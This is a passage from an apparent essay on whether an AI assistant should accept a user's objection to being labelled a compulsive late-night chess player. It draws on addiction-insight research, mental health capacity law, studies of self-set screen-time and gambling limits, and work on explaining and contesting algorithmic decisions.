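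Questionnaires have a different weakness, which is that a low awareness score may reflect a milder problem. In *The neural correlates of illness awareness in addiction*, Kyte, Song and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of 20 people seeking treatment while they agreed or disagreed with statements about having an illness and needing help. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was consistent with awareness of the illness, then chose a cut-off that put ten people in an "impaired" group and ten in an "intact" one. The impaired group had milder alcohol and drug problems, with an average score of 18.8 on the severity questionnaires against 29.7 for the intact group. Some of them may have rejected the statements because they fitted them less well. The differences in brain activity between the groups were no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for severity.

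It's also unclear whether the measures capture a single thing. In *Link Between Perception of Treatment Need and Craving Reports in Addiction*, people with severe addictions who saw less need for treatment also reported less craving. The researchers suggest that poor insight may make people worse at reporting craving, but craving less might also have led the participants to see less need for treatment. In the picture study, by contrast, the unaware cocaine users reported about twice as much craving as the aware ones.

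A London study shows how much people's answers depend on what they are asked. In *Insight into cannabis use disorder in people with psychotic disorders*, Chesney, Lloyd and colleagues (2026) interviewed 62 people who had both a psychotic disorder and a cannabis use disorder, usually a severe one. Their average awareness of having a cannabis disorder was 3.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and 58 per cent said cannabis improved their mental health. Yet 53 per cent wanted to use less or stop. Thirty of those who scored lowest on awareness also filled in a questionnaire about their cannabis habits, and 14 of them gave answers that indicated a possible disorder. It seems that many people will reject the label but still describe their habits and wishes frankly. Dana might deny that she is compulsive but, if asked differently, say that she would like to play one night a week instead of four.

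The sample was 95 per cent male. All participants had a diagnosis, so the results can't show how often people without a disorder would give the same answers. There is even less evidence on behavioural addictions. *A Triadic Neurocognitive Approach to Addiction for Clinical Interventions* describes an experiment in which pathological gamblers sorted strings of letters by a hidden rule and rated their confidence in each answer. They were poor at judging which of their answers were right. That suggests a broad weakness in self-assessment, but sorting letters is very different from judging whether one's evenings are well spent.

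### Consenting to heroin

Philosophers have debated a more extreme version of Dana's case. Several countries prescribe heroin to addicted patients for whom other treatments have failed, and the patient must consent before a doctor or researcher can supply it. In 2002 Louis Charland doubted that such patients could consent. Consent requires the ability to choose freely, and he argued that decisions about heroin are subject to compulsions "that usually nullify any semblance of voluntary choice" (quoted by Pickard). Applied to Dana, his argument would make her request for another game worthless as evidence, whatever the time of day.

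Foddy and Savulescu answered in 2006 that people who approach a research team are likely to be sober and able to think clearly. They argued that only an irresistible force makes a choice non-autonomous, and that the desire for heroin is strong but resistible. They also denied that wanting something harmful is itself evidence of compulsive thinking. If it were, a doctor could infer incapacity from the choice in dispute, and an assistant could infer compulsion from Dana's wish to play.

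Neil Levy accepted that addicted people make choices but thought that Foddy and Savulescu had missed how addiction impairs autonomy. His *Autonomy and Addiction* (2006) bases autonomy on extended agency, the ability to carry out plans over time. On his account, an addicted person keeps reversing her decisions, so she can't unify her life around a single idea of what is good, even if none of her choices is compelled. In a later paper on informed consent, he argued that addicted people choose against their genuine preferences only in certain circumstances, and that heroin trials and treatment programmes don't reproduce those circumstances. A patient may therefore be able to give valid consent at a clinic even if her choice on a street corner would not show what she really prefers.

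Levy's position fits the table well. Dana has the same habit when she objects at 12:40 a.m. as when she objects at breakfast, but she makes the first objection in the circumstances in which she is most likely to reverse herself. His account gives a reason to ask her again, though it doesn't make the 12:40 objection false.

Pickard's argument complicates the case for the objector. She accepts much of the evidence that addicted people respond to incentives and can often refrain. But if they can refrain, something other than inability has to explain why they carry on despite the harm. One possible explanation is that they don't straightforwardly know about the harm, since people can be wrong about the effects of behaviour they control. Showing that Dana could stop for $20 therefore answers Charland but leaves open whether her objection is well informed.

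A legal test of capacity would not settle the matter either. In England and Wales, a person has capacity if she can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision. An unwise decision doesn't show that she lacks capacity. Dana would almost certainly pass this test at 12:40. An assistant that tested only for capacity would accept every objection from a user who passed, including objections the user regretted the next morning.

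### "Lack of insight" before a tribunal

Mental health tribunals routinely weigh objections of this kind. In England, a patient detained in hospital can apply to a panel of a judge, a psychiatrist and a specialist lay member. The legal grounds for detention don't mention insight, but the tribunal's 2013 practice direction requires the clinician's report to summarise the patient's insight and likely willingness to accept medication.

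A clinician may argue to a tribunal that a patient is well because of her medication, doesn't believe she is ill, and will stop taking it if she goes home. The clinician is using her denial to predict what she will do, and her history can support or undermine that prediction. If she has stopped three times and returned to hospital each time, the tribunal has good reason to worry. The reasoning becomes circular if the tribunal also treats her refusal of treatment as evidence that she is ill, because it then counts one fact twice.

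Some measures of insight make it easy to treat an objection as a symptom. *Instruments for assessing insight in psychosis*, a review of clinicians' scales, describes an influential model in which compliance with treatment is one of three components of insight. Chesney and colleagues used a rating of insight in psychosis that counts denying a need for treatment as a sign of poor insight. Studies of addiction often define insight similarly. According to *Sex differences in cue-evoked drug-seeking tendencies among abstinent individuals*, it commonly includes acknowledging the need for behavioural change. By that definition, Frankfurt's willing addict lacks insight however well he understands his condition, because he doesn't want to change.

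Kate Diesfeld and Stefan Sjöström examined how a mental health board in Victoria, Australia, used the concept of insight, and argued in 2007 that its meaning is flexible enough to suit many purposes. A patient who disputes her diagnosis is judged to lack insight, and one who accepts it but dislikes the drugs may be too.

Courts have set some limits on treating a patient's objection as a symptom. Scott Starson, a Canadian patient, refused medication because he said it dulled his thinking. A review board found him incapable of deciding, largely because it thought he was in denial about his illness. In *Starson v. Swayze* (2003), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a ruling that overturned this finding. The majority held that a patient doesn't have to call his condition an illness or agree with his doctor about its cause, but must be able to recognise that he may be affected by its manifestations.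 Starson had said that his mind did not work like other people's, which counted in his favour.

The Supreme Court of Victoria reached a similar result in 2018 in the case of a patient known as PBU, who had refused electroconvulsive treatment. He accepted that he had mental health problems but not that he had schizophrenia, and the court held that a lower tribunal had been wrong to find him incapable on that ground. Under an English guideline on decision-making issued the same year, capacity and insight are distinct concepts, and a practitioner who relies on a lack of insight must record what the term means in that case and how it affects the person's capacity.

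Accepting an objection can also turn out badly. Starson remained in hospital without medication, and his condition worsened. In 2005 a board again found him incapable, and doctors treated him.

The Canadian distinction applies well to Dana. The assistant shouldn't require her to accept the word "compulsive" before it takes her seriously. It can ask whether she recognises the behaviour the label is based on, for example that she meant to stop at midnight on three nights last week and did not. If she agrees and explains why it doesn't trouble her, her objection deserves much more weight than if she can't see the pattern at all.

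### Giving a speaker too little credit

Some of these patients suffer what Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) calls testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of a prejudice about the kind of person she is. In one of Fricker's examples, from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé. The fiancé's father dismisses this as female intuition. As she becomes more distressed at not being believed, she seems to the men around her more like the hysterical woman they took her for.

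Paul Crichton, Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd argued in 2017 that psychiatric patients are especially exposed to this kind of injustice. Labelling users "compulsive" could expose them to it too, since people already tend to think that addicts lie.

Fricker holds that the credibility a hearer gives a speaker should match the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. A hearer can misjudge this innocently, so not every disbelieved speaker suffers an injustice. If compulsive players really did object to a message during a game more often than others, an assistant that gave such objections little weight would not be prejudiced. A low estimate of credibility is wrong when it resists correction. An assistant that counted every denial as a symptom would resist correction by design, even if its designers had no prejudice against chess players.

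*Situating Vulnerability* asks systems to take a user's description of her own situation "as evidence rather than as symptom". It would also require that her disagreement affect the interaction and that the system's assessments expire rather than become lasting labels. These are good rules for an assistant that knows little about its users. But a symptom is also a kind of evidence. An assistant that takes Dana's account seriously may still learn little from an objection she makes in the middle of a game, and it should then give her a better occasion to make her case.

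### Five tests for an objection

A designer might look for features that are more common in the objections of contented users than in those of compulsive ones, most obviously timing. Asking at breakfast removes the waiting opponent and most of the tiredness, though a nurse who has just come off a night shift would still be tired. It doesn't remove denial. Pickard thinks denial can arise because merely contemplating stopping is painful, which can be as true at breakfast as at midnight. She quotes a man who took drugs and then drank heavily from childhood until middle age, and who said that his denial had set in before he tried anything.

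Testing whether an objection is stable works on the same principle as the cooling-off period for changing a goal. But a firmly held false belief will survive a delay as easily as a settled view, and may be among the most stable things about a person. If 60 per cent of compulsive users kept up their objections for a day, instead of the 20 per cent in the table, a sustained objection would lower the probability of compulsion only from 25 to 22 per cent. A contented user who is busy with a job and two children may also not bother to object twice.

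Dana could give reasons that a reviewer can check. If she says she plays late because her friend abroad is free only then, the reviewer can use the logs to count how many of her games were with that friend. If it was 3 out of 40, her reason is true of those games but explains little of the pattern. The drinker's doctor would likewise have rejected his theory about scar tissue. However, this test favours people who argue well, and a fluent person in denial may have prepared excellent reasons. It is also unfair to people who simply enjoy a hobby, because "I like it" can't be checked, and nobody asks people who read late at night for a better reason.

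Willingness to accept a trial break, such as two weeks without chess after midnight, may not show whether someone's play is compulsive. A contented player might refuse because she would miss her friend and sees no reason to prove anything, while a compulsive player might agree in order to prove she has no problem. *Addiction, Self-Signalling and the Deep Self* argues that an addicted person can easily produce apparent evidence that she has no real addiction, and that she does best to avoid sending herself such signals at all. Two weeks of abstinence can be such a signal, since Dana may keep the break because she knows it will end.

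A break can also mislead in the other direction. Pickard points out that a person who stops for a short time may see no improvement, because the harm takes longer to mend or has other causes. If someone drinks partly because his marriage is unhappy, and the drinking also damages the marriage, two weeks without drinking won't repair the marriage. Dana might give up chess for two weeks, sleep no better, miss her friend, and conclude in good faith that chess was never the problem. She would learn more from a break of several months, but she would then spend those months under the restriction she disputes.

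The remaining test compares the objection with goals the user set earlier. If her profile limits her to two games, her demand for five conflicts with it. If the profile doesn't mention chess, or she wrote in it that late games with her friend matter to her, her objection is consistent with her goals. But a user in denial would never have written the limit, so the test catches only users who once admitted a problem, and penalises them for their candour. A willing addict also passes, since his goals match his craving.

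Combining all five tests helps less than it might seem to, because they probably overlap. Suppose each feature were twice as common among contented users as among compulsive ones. If the tests were independent, a user who passed all five would have about a 1 per cent chance of being compulsive, down from 25. If they all detected the same thing, such as a calm and articulate manner, passing five would mean no more than passing one, and the chance would be 14 per cent. The true figure is probably somewhere between, and only data could show where. Users would also learn the tests. A compulsive player who knew that objections count more at breakfast could wait until then to object.

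### Learning the rates without circular labels

To measure how often compulsive users object to being flagged, a researcher first has to know which users are compulsive, and the obvious ways of finding out are affected by whether users deny it. Suppose there are 100 compulsive players, half of whom admit it and half of whom deny it. A questionnaire labels the 50 who admit it as compulsive and the other 50 as contented. If all the deniers object to a flag and none of the others do, the data will show that compulsive players never object, when in fact 50 per cent of them do. The assistant will then learn to treat any objection as proof that the user is not compulsive.

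Labels taken from reviewers' decisions can introduce the opposite error. If reviewers regard denial as a symptom, they will confirm more flags on people who object. Their belief will then create a pattern in the labels, and the assistant will learn from it that compulsive users object a great deal.

A better study would set the labels before anybody objects, using questions that don't mention a problem. Researchers could ask volunteers, on a weekend afternoon, how many nights a week they would like to play late and whether they have tried to play less, then check a month of logs to see what they did. Someone who wants to play late one night a week, has tried to cut down and still does it four nights a week would count as compulsive in the sense used here, whether or not she would accept the word. The cannabis users who rejected the diagnosis but wanted to use less suggest that people will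 often answer such questions honestly.

The assistant would then send every flagged volunteer the same notice, with only a reminder attached. Volunteers would be randomly assigned to receive it during a game, to receive it the next morning, or to have to repeat an objection after a day. The person counting the objections would not know the labels. Comparing the groups would give a pair of rates for each way of asking.

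Some labels would still be wrong, and the effect depends on why. Suppose 20 per cent of compulsive users and 70 per cent of contented users object, but only 80 per cent of the people labelled compulsive are compulsive, and only 90 per cent of those labelled contented are contented. If the errors are unrelated to objecting, the measured rates will be 30 and 65 per cent. An objection would then appear to lower the probability that a user is compulsive from 25 to 13 per cent, when it should lower it to 9. Random errors therefore make objections look less informative than they are. If compulsive users who deny the problem also misreport how often they want to play, objections will instead look too convincing.

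In 1980 S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter showed how to estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests when no label is certain. Researchers apply both tests to two populations, one of which has a higher rate of the condition. Here the tests could be the weekend questions and the objection, and the populations could be players of one-minute games and players who take days over a move. The method assumes that each test is equally accurate in both populations and that their errors are independent. The second assumption is doubtful here because both tests would probably be wrong about a user in denial, for the same reason.

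The researchers could check for this by asking everyone again after six months, when some will have given up late chess for unrelated reasons, such as a new job. People who no longer play late have less reason to defend it. If many of those who objected and have since quit say the flag was right, the first labels missed a good deal of denial. Their later answers may also be wrong, since people who have given something up may exaggerate how compulsive it was.

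An outside body should run the study, because the company can influence the result through its choice of objection form. A tedious form might draw objections from 5 per cent of compulsive users and 10 per cent of contented ones. Each objection would be as informative as one made the next morning, because contented users would still be twice as likely to object, but about 68 of the 75 contented users would never do so.

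No assistant has such figures yet. Until someone collects them, a bare "I'm fine" gives Dana's assistant no good reason to raise or lower its estimate of one in four. A specific detail it can check, such as her friend's time zone, could still justify a change.

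## Whether people keep to the goals they set

Dana can edit her goal profile instead of disputing the label. This works only if her edits mostly reflect considered judgment. If she sets a limit on Sunday and removes it on Tuesday because she has just lost a game, the profile reflects her latest mood, and the assistant learns little more from it than from her logs.

Researchers have studied how people set and loosen limits on phones, websites and gambling accounts. In these studies the software applied a fixed rule and no AI assistant had classified anyone, so they are more relevant to the profile than to how Dana would react to being judged.

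### Limits that start tomorrow

The most relevant experiment is in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022). They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in spring 2020 and had them install an Android app that recorded their screen time. A random 60 per cent could also use it to set daily limits on any other app. The limits were optional, and any change to them took effect the next day.

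When a limit ran out, the phone closed the app. Most participants could then "snooze" the limit by asking for extra minutes that day. Participants were randomly assigned to get those minutes immediately, after 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all. Most could therefore loosen a limit in two ways, either with a lasting change that took effect the next day or with a one-day extension that started much sooner.

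Allcott and colleagues analysed 1,933 people who finished their study. Over twelve weeks, those who could set limits spent 22 minutes a day (16 per cent) less on social media, YouTube and web browsers than those who could not. At some point 89 per cent of them set a limit low enough to restrict their usual use, and 78 per cent still had one more than three weeks after the last survey. Only about 4 per cent permanently opted out of the limits. This is encouraging for a goal profile, because most people set limits without being paid to and kept them for months.

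Participants did not keep strictly to their limits, however. Without any snoozing, the limits would have cut 53 minutes a day from their earlier use of all apps. The actual reduction was much smaller, mainly because people snoozed. About 12 of the 22 minutes also moved to other apps on the same phone. If Dana's limit covers only chess, she may watch chess videos at one in the morning instead.

The experiment could show how long a delay people need, but the 2022 paper combined the five snooze rules in its analysis. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), describes the comparison between the rules as forthcoming. An appendix to the 2022 paper reports that 93 to 95 per cent of each group completed the final survey, with no significant difference between groups. So the stricter rules don't seem to have made people leave the study, though the $25 they earned for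 finishing may have kept them in it.

### A third of social media use

Allcott and colleagues also estimated how much use comes from poor self-control. In their model, a person planning ahead values x hours of use at u(x), but when the time comes she acts as if its value were

u(x) + γx,

where γ is the strength of temptation. She may expect a weaker temptation than she will feel, in which case she underestimates her future use. People without limits or payments did underestimate it, by about 6 minutes a day, even though the surveys had just reminded them of their recent use.

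Habit makes the effect larger because, as in Becker and Murphy's model, past use makes further use more attractive. To measure this, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. During the three weeks of payments, use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower in the three after that.

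The main estimate assumes that the limits removed all temptation, which gives an immediate reduction of 22 minutes a day. Using less now also weakens the habit, so people want less later. With the full effect of the weaker habit included, the estimated total reduction is 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of use.

That figure is a share of minutes, not of people, so it can't supply the number of compulsive users missing from the earlier calculations. In the model, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. The model also uses what people choose in advance as the standard, which Sugden would dispute. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys led them through setting limits that matched their stated ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect that merely offering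 the feature would have had a smaller effect.

Not everyone wants to be bound, either. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limit feature for three weeks, but about 42 per cent would give up nothing. In an experiment on privacy choices, *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) found that 10 per cent of people paid to commit themselves in advance and 14.4 per cent paid to keep their options open. This result is a reason to leave precommitment optional in Dana's profile, although choosing how much personal data to give away is different from a habit like late-night chess.

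### No limit now, but ask again next time

*Not Now, Ask Later* (Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein, 2021) found much less persistence among users of HabitLab, a browser extension that makes distracting websites harder to use. An easy setting might show a timer, while a hard one might close the page after a countdown. The harder settings worked better. The median visit to Facebook lasted 135 seconds with a hard setting and 199 seconds with none.

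When users installed the HabitLab extension, most of the 8,372 who answered wanted some obstacle on distracting sites, usually an easy one. HabitLab later asked users to choose again as they opened a distracting site. Among the 1,240 users who made at least 200 such choices, 73 per cent were choosing no obstacle by the 200th.

In another part of the study, 644 users also chose whether HabitLab should ask again at the next visit or in an hour, a day or a week. Users most often chose to have no obstacle now and to be asked again at the next visit. Kovacs and colleagues compare this to a dieter who breaks the diet "just this once" and means to resume tomorrow. But users seldom resumed. Even when the researchers simulated asking only once a week, a user's previous answer correctly predicted the next one 92.8 per cent of the time.

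This result is only limited evidence against an editable profile, because HabitLab asked users when they were already opening the site and applied their answer immediately. The median answer took 1.55 seconds. Users' choices are therefore closer to what Dana would do with an override at 12:40 than to what she would write in her profile on a Sunday afternoon. The researchers suggest asking people in advance what difficulty they will want.

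The 1,240 users are also an unusual group, because they kept the extension and visited distracting sites often enough to answer 200 times. Anyone who successfully cut down and stopped visiting those sites would not be among them. The researchers did not ask whether people regretted their choices.

### Gambling limits and self-exclusion

Gambling researchers can measure money as well as time, and their results are less encouraging than those from studies of phone use. In 2008, Sarah Nelson and colleagues reported on about 47,000 customers of the betting company bwin, 567 of whom had set their own limits. Those 567 placed fewer bets afterwards but did not stake less on each one. Because they chose to set limits, they may have been about to cut down anyway.

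A randomised trial avoids that problem. Ekaterina Ivanova, Kristoffer Magnusson and Per Carlbring (2019) tested a prompt inviting new customers of a Finnish gambling site to set a deposit limit of any size. Nearly half of those who saw the prompt set a limit, compared with fewer than one in ten of the others. Yet the two groups lost similar amounts over the following 90 days. Many of the prompted customers may have chosen limits too high to affect them, whereas the phone users had help matching their limits to a stated ideal. Similarly, an entry that Dana accepts just to dismiss a message may do nothing for her.

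Self-exclusion is stricter. Sweden's national register doesn't let people end a fixed exclusion early, so those who change their minds can end up breaching it instead of asking to end it. In a 2020 survey of Swedish online gamblers, Anders Håkansson and Carolina Widinghoff found that 38 per cent of those who had ever excluded themselves had gambled despite the exclusion. The true rate is probably lower, because a survey of online gamblers would have missed many people who excluded themselves and stopped.

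These gambling studies did not ask why a customer raised a limit or got round an exclusion.

### Waiting a few seconds or minutes

Some apps impose a much shorter delay. One of them, called one sec, makes users pause for a few seconds before a chosen app opens, then lets them cancel. David Grüning, Frederik Riedel and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen (2023) followed 280 of its users for six weeks. The users gave up on 36 per cent of their attempts to open an app, and in the sixth week they made 37 per cent fewer attempts than in the first. The study had no control group, the users had sought out one sec themselves, and Riedel developed it.

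The same researchers ran a separate experiment with 500 people to see which parts of the design mattered. The option to back out had the largest effect and the delay also helped, but a message encouraging people to think did not. Any waiting screen in Dana's profile should therefore have a button that closes the chess site, and it probably doesn't need a message about sleep.

Allcott and colleagues explain why a short wait might be enough. If temptation fades quickly, people feel less of it when deciding about use some minutes from now than when deciding about use right now. They can still have the extra time if they really want it. It is harder to say how much delay is too much. As *SwitchTube* (2026) describes, people ignore a limit that is easy to dismiss and may abandon a tool that is too strict.

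A binding rule can nevertheless do more than a reminder. *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (2026) reports that learners studied more regularly because of a scheme that let them enter an online learning platform only if they had booked the session. An earlier randomised trial of unenforced scheduling prompts had found no effect. The platform, however, did not assign learners to its scheme at random. It also checked attendance automatically and applied the rule to everyone, so the benefit may not have come only from the rule being binding.

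### Learning or relapse

Someone who loosens a limit may have learned that it was wrong, rather than relapsed while still endorsing it. Before September, Dana had never lived with a limit of two games. Suppose she then finds that she and her friend like to play the best of three, so the limit regularly stops them with the match tied. Raising it to three would be a sensible correction.

Kovacs and colleagues consider several explanations of this kind for the slide they observed. Some people may have installed HabitLab to meet a deadline that has now passed. Others may have started to find the obstacles more distracting than helpful. Some may have chosen to keep being asked because the question was a useful reminder, though it did not measurably shorten their visits.

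A first limit can also be too weak. John argues in *When Commitment Fails* that people who misjudge their own self-control often choose the wrong commitment. In her experiment in the Philippines, savers chose the penalty they would pay for missing instalments, and 55 per cent defaulted. One explanation that fits her data is that they set the penalties too low to change their behaviour. So if Dana keeps breaking her limit, the assistant should not assume that she needs a looser one. It could offer her a stricter or a looser limit and let her choose in the morning.

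The assistant could record several things that would help to tell learning from relapse:

| What to record | More likely with learning | More likely with relapse |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the request | Spread across the day | Just after the limit stops a game |
| Answer the next day | She confirms the change | She drops it |
| Later changes | One or two, then a stable limit | Repeated loosening |
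| Reinstated limits | Rare | Common after a bad night |
| View a month later | She wishes she had changed it sooner | She wishes the limit had held |

None of these is conclusive. Dana only encounters the limit at midnight, so she wouldn't find out until then that it interrupts her matches. A person who never reinstates a limit may have learned that she doesn't need it, or may have given up, as many HabitLab users seem to have done. Later regret is the most direct evidence, but she would report none if her standards had slipped as her bedtime got later.

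Even a count of confirmed requests can be misread. Suppose 100 users ask at night to loosen a limit, and 55 confirm the next day. Perhaps half of the 100 had learned something and half were relapsing, and 90 per cent of the first group (45 users) confirmed but only 20 per cent of the second (10 users). Or perhaps all 100 had learned something, and 45 of them forgot to confirm. In the second case, a designer who saw only the total might think the delay had prevented 45 relapses when it had prevented none.

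The assistant's maker could find out more by granting a random half of such requests immediately and delaying the rest. A month later, researchers would ask everyone in both groups, including those who never confirmed, whether they wished the limit had changed. In the first case, only 5 of the 45 who didn't confirm had a considered reason to loosen the limit. In the second, all 45 did, and many would probably be annoyed. If people whose limits changed immediately regretted it much more often than people who had to wait, the delay would be working as intended.

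### How long Dana should wait

The 24-hour delay in Dana's profile is a reasonable starting point. Allcott and colleagues delayed lasting changes until the next day, and few people abandoned their limits. But everyone in the limit group had that rule, so the experiment can't show that a day works better than an hour or a week. It also didn't test the confirmation between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. HabitLab offers indirect support for that part, since users who chose at the moment of temptation loosened their settings and seldom went back.

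A wait of minutes might be enough for a one-night extension. On the compulsion reading of Dana's logs, a game is worth 2 to her, sleep is worth 3 and an invitation adds a pull of 3, so she plays as long as the pull is greater than 1. If the pull halves every ten minutes, it falls to 1 after about 16 minutes, so a 20-minute wait would work but a 5-minute wait would not. If it halves only every hour, she would have to wait about 95 minutes. On the hobby reading, the game is worth 5 to her, and she would still want to play after any of these waits.

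These figures are invented, and a new invitation would renew the urge to play, so the assistant would have to hold invitations back during the wait. A 20-minute wait at 12:40 also keeps Dana up until one before she has made a move. If she then plays, she loses more sleep than she would have without the delay. This problem hardly arises when someone wants ten more minutes of Instagram at lunch. For a bedtime limit, it is probably better to keep the two passes a month, which take effect immediately, and make every other change wait until daytime.

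The assistant shouldn't ask about the limit every night. In a trial with 1,108 HabitLab users, those asked on a quarter of their visits abandoned the extension at a rate 22 per cent lower than those asked every time. One confirmation for each requested change is enough, and Dana should have to enter the new number herself, since a single tap can take only a second and a half.

The designer should also be willing to revise the delay. If most users confirm their changes after a day and still stand by them a month later, the wait mainly keeps contented players from their games, and the designer should shorten it. If many confirm and then regret it, a second confirmation some days later would be worth testing before a longer lockout, which might lead people to delete the profile.

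## Whether explanations and appeals correct mistakes

Dana can loosen a limit in her goal profile without persuading anyone, but her assistant may still classify the late games as compulsive. To remove that label she has to dispute it, and she can dispute only what she knows about. Twelve teachers in Houston won a similar argument in court in 2017. Lyons and colleagues recount that the teachers' school district had used a statistical score to end teachers' contracts. The company behind the score kept its method secret, so the teachers had no meaningful way to challenge the result.

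### Four explanations for Dana

The assistant could explain its flag by listing the data it used, naming the factors that weighed most, giving a counterfactual (what would have changed the outcome), or stating the norm it applied (what it counts as compulsive and why).

| Explanation | What the assistant might tell Dana | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | "You played after midnight on 17 of the last 30 nights." | Correct the count |
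| Main factors | "Late starts weighed most, then quick rematches." | Decide which records to check |
| Counterfactual | "With two late nights a week, I would not have flagged you." | Spot some errors, or avoid the next flag |
| Norm | "I count play as compulsive when it runs past a bedtime you set, because I assume you would stop if you could." | Dispute the label |

With the data, Dana can point out that her brother played on three of those nights. The factors and the counterfactual help her find such errors faster and also show her how to stay below the threshold. But she may still not know what the assistant means by "compulsive". Once she has the norm, she can reply that playing past a bedtime doesn't show that she is unable to stop.

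She could sometimes guess the rule from the other explanations. For example, if the assistant didn't flag her in the earlier test with novels, she could infer that it treats chess as suspect in itself. It would be easier if the maker wrote the rule down.

Stating the classifier's norm honestly may be awkward for its maker. A classifier trained on gamblers who later excluded themselves contains no definition of compulsion, so the honest wording would be "your record resembles the records of people who later asked us to bar them". This sounds much less authoritative than "compulsive", and Dana could easily point out that many people who exclude themselves have no gambling problem.

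Australian administrative law offers a model for a fuller explanation. A person with the right to appeal against a government decision can request a statement of reasons, which should contain the findings of fact, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. Lyons and colleagues doubt that an opaque algorithm, or an official using one, could easily produce the same information.

### What an explanation can prove

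Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, work out what evidence should lead a decision-maker to reverse a decision. Their framework suits cases where someone must guess a fact they can't observe, such as whether a borrower will repay.

Applied to Dana, let y be 1 if she is compulsive and 0 if she isn't. Let x be her true record, p(x) the probability that a person with that record is compulsive, and τ the threshold for acting. A decision is normatively correct if it matches y. It is epistemically correct if it matches what her record supports, which means acting only when

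p(x) > τ.

The actual decision may fail because the company's estimate of p is wrong or its copy of x is faulty. Suppose 70 per cent of people with Dana's record are compulsive and the threshold for a block is 60 per cent. Blocking her is then epistemically correct even if she belongs to the other 30 per cent. She needs evidence from outside the record to show that the assistant is wrong about her.

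Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the usual explanation tools fail to meet both standards, even for people whose intuitions are sound. Suppose Dana learns that the assistant didn't flag a player with two late nights a week, and she is right that she and that player deserve the same treatment. Then the assistant has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may be that it didn't flag the other player.

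A tool called LIME approximates the model near Dana's record with a simple weighted sum, which shows whether each factor raises or lowers her score. If it showed that taking breaks between games raised her score, she could fairly call that backwards. But this would prove only that some estimate for records near hers is wrong. Even if the assistant put her probability at 0.8 when the true figure was 0.65, the block would still stand. Another tool, Anchors, looks for conditions that nearly always settle the outcome for similar records. If those conditions conflict with a good reason Dana gives, that again proves only that there is an error somewhere near her record. Most models make errors somewhere, so neither finding is much of a reason to reverse her flag.

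Freiesleben and colleagues think three other kinds of evidence can justify a reversal, including incorrect data. If removing Dana's brother's games from the data lowers the estimate from 0.65 to 0.5, the company can keep the block only by doubting its own model. To discover this, Dana has to see the data and be able to run the model on the corrected version.

Another is overruling evidence, which is relevant facts the model never considered, such as a friend abroad who is free only at midnight. The argument for admitting it is that an ideal classifier does no worse on average with more information. The number of mistakes can rise if the threshold isn't one half, but their expected harm can't, provided the threshold reflects how harmful each kind of mistake is. Here Dana has to explain why the friend matters, because the company has no model of how friends abroad affect the probability.

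The last is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices would have produced models that perform about as well but disagree about individuals. Suppose the assistant's maker trains 20 such models and 13 of them flag Dana. If her record supports a flag, the 7 that didn't flag her are wrong, and if it doesn't, the 13 that did are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 35 per cent chance of being wrong about her.

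This warning is useful, but the guaranteed minimum can never exceed 50 per cent, so it can't show on its own that a flag is more likely wrong than right. It also misses any error that all the models share. If all 20 were trained on the same doubtful labels, they might all classify Dana the same wrong way.

All three kinds of evidence can show only whether the company applied its own standard correctly. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside disputes over the standard itself, such as whether a school should penalise students for using AI in exams. The omission matters less for loans, because a borrower who gets the money eventually repays it or doesn't. No later event will settle whether Dana was compulsive, and much of her dispute is about what should count as compulsive.

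### Where counterfactuals fall short

A counterfactual can still help Dana if she only needs to start a review. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, reviewed or corrected. The information has to show a serious possibility of error, which is less than a person would need to overturn the decision. By this test, the comparison with novels might get Dana a review, although it would not be enough to overturn the decision.

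Huang and Grote distinguish contestability from recourse, which helps a person get a better decision next time. "With two late nights a week, I would not have flagged you" is a typical example of recourse, because Dana can learn from it how to change but the present flag goes unquestioned.

Their examples show that a person may need luck to find a mistake from a counterfactual. Aisha is refused a mortgage because the bank has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. She can discover the error if the bank happens to tell her what ratio would have been low enough, because hers already is. Other counterfactuals wouldn't reveal it, and showing her the record would have been simpler. Yaojun, a vegan, learns that a hospital's model would not have predicted chronic fatigue if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets often contain less iron, but he has thalassaemia, a blood condition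 in which patients tend to have too much iron. He can use the counterfactual only if he knows enough medicine to see why it doesn't fit him.

Many counterfactuals are also true at once. The assistant might not have flagged Dana if she had played two nights a week, or stopped at half past twelve, or spent the same hours reading. A company that wanted to defend its label would mention the two nights and leave out the reading. Huang and Grote borrow the term "explanation hacking" for this. Dana also can't easily ask for all the relevant counterfactuals. She would need seven tests to find out whether the assistant is penalising her for chess, for one-minute games or for foreign opponents, alone or in combination. With ten such features she would need 1,023.

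Huang and Grote, like Stewart, therefore want people to be able to test the model themselves, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. The number of questions has to be limited, because someone who could ask thousands might reconstruct the model or extract other people's data. So Dana would have to choose between testing her best guess thoroughly and trying several guesses.

### The legal duty to explain

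European law entitles people to an explanation of some automated decisions, though perhaps not the one Dana needs. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If a company claims the information is a trade secret, it must show it to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

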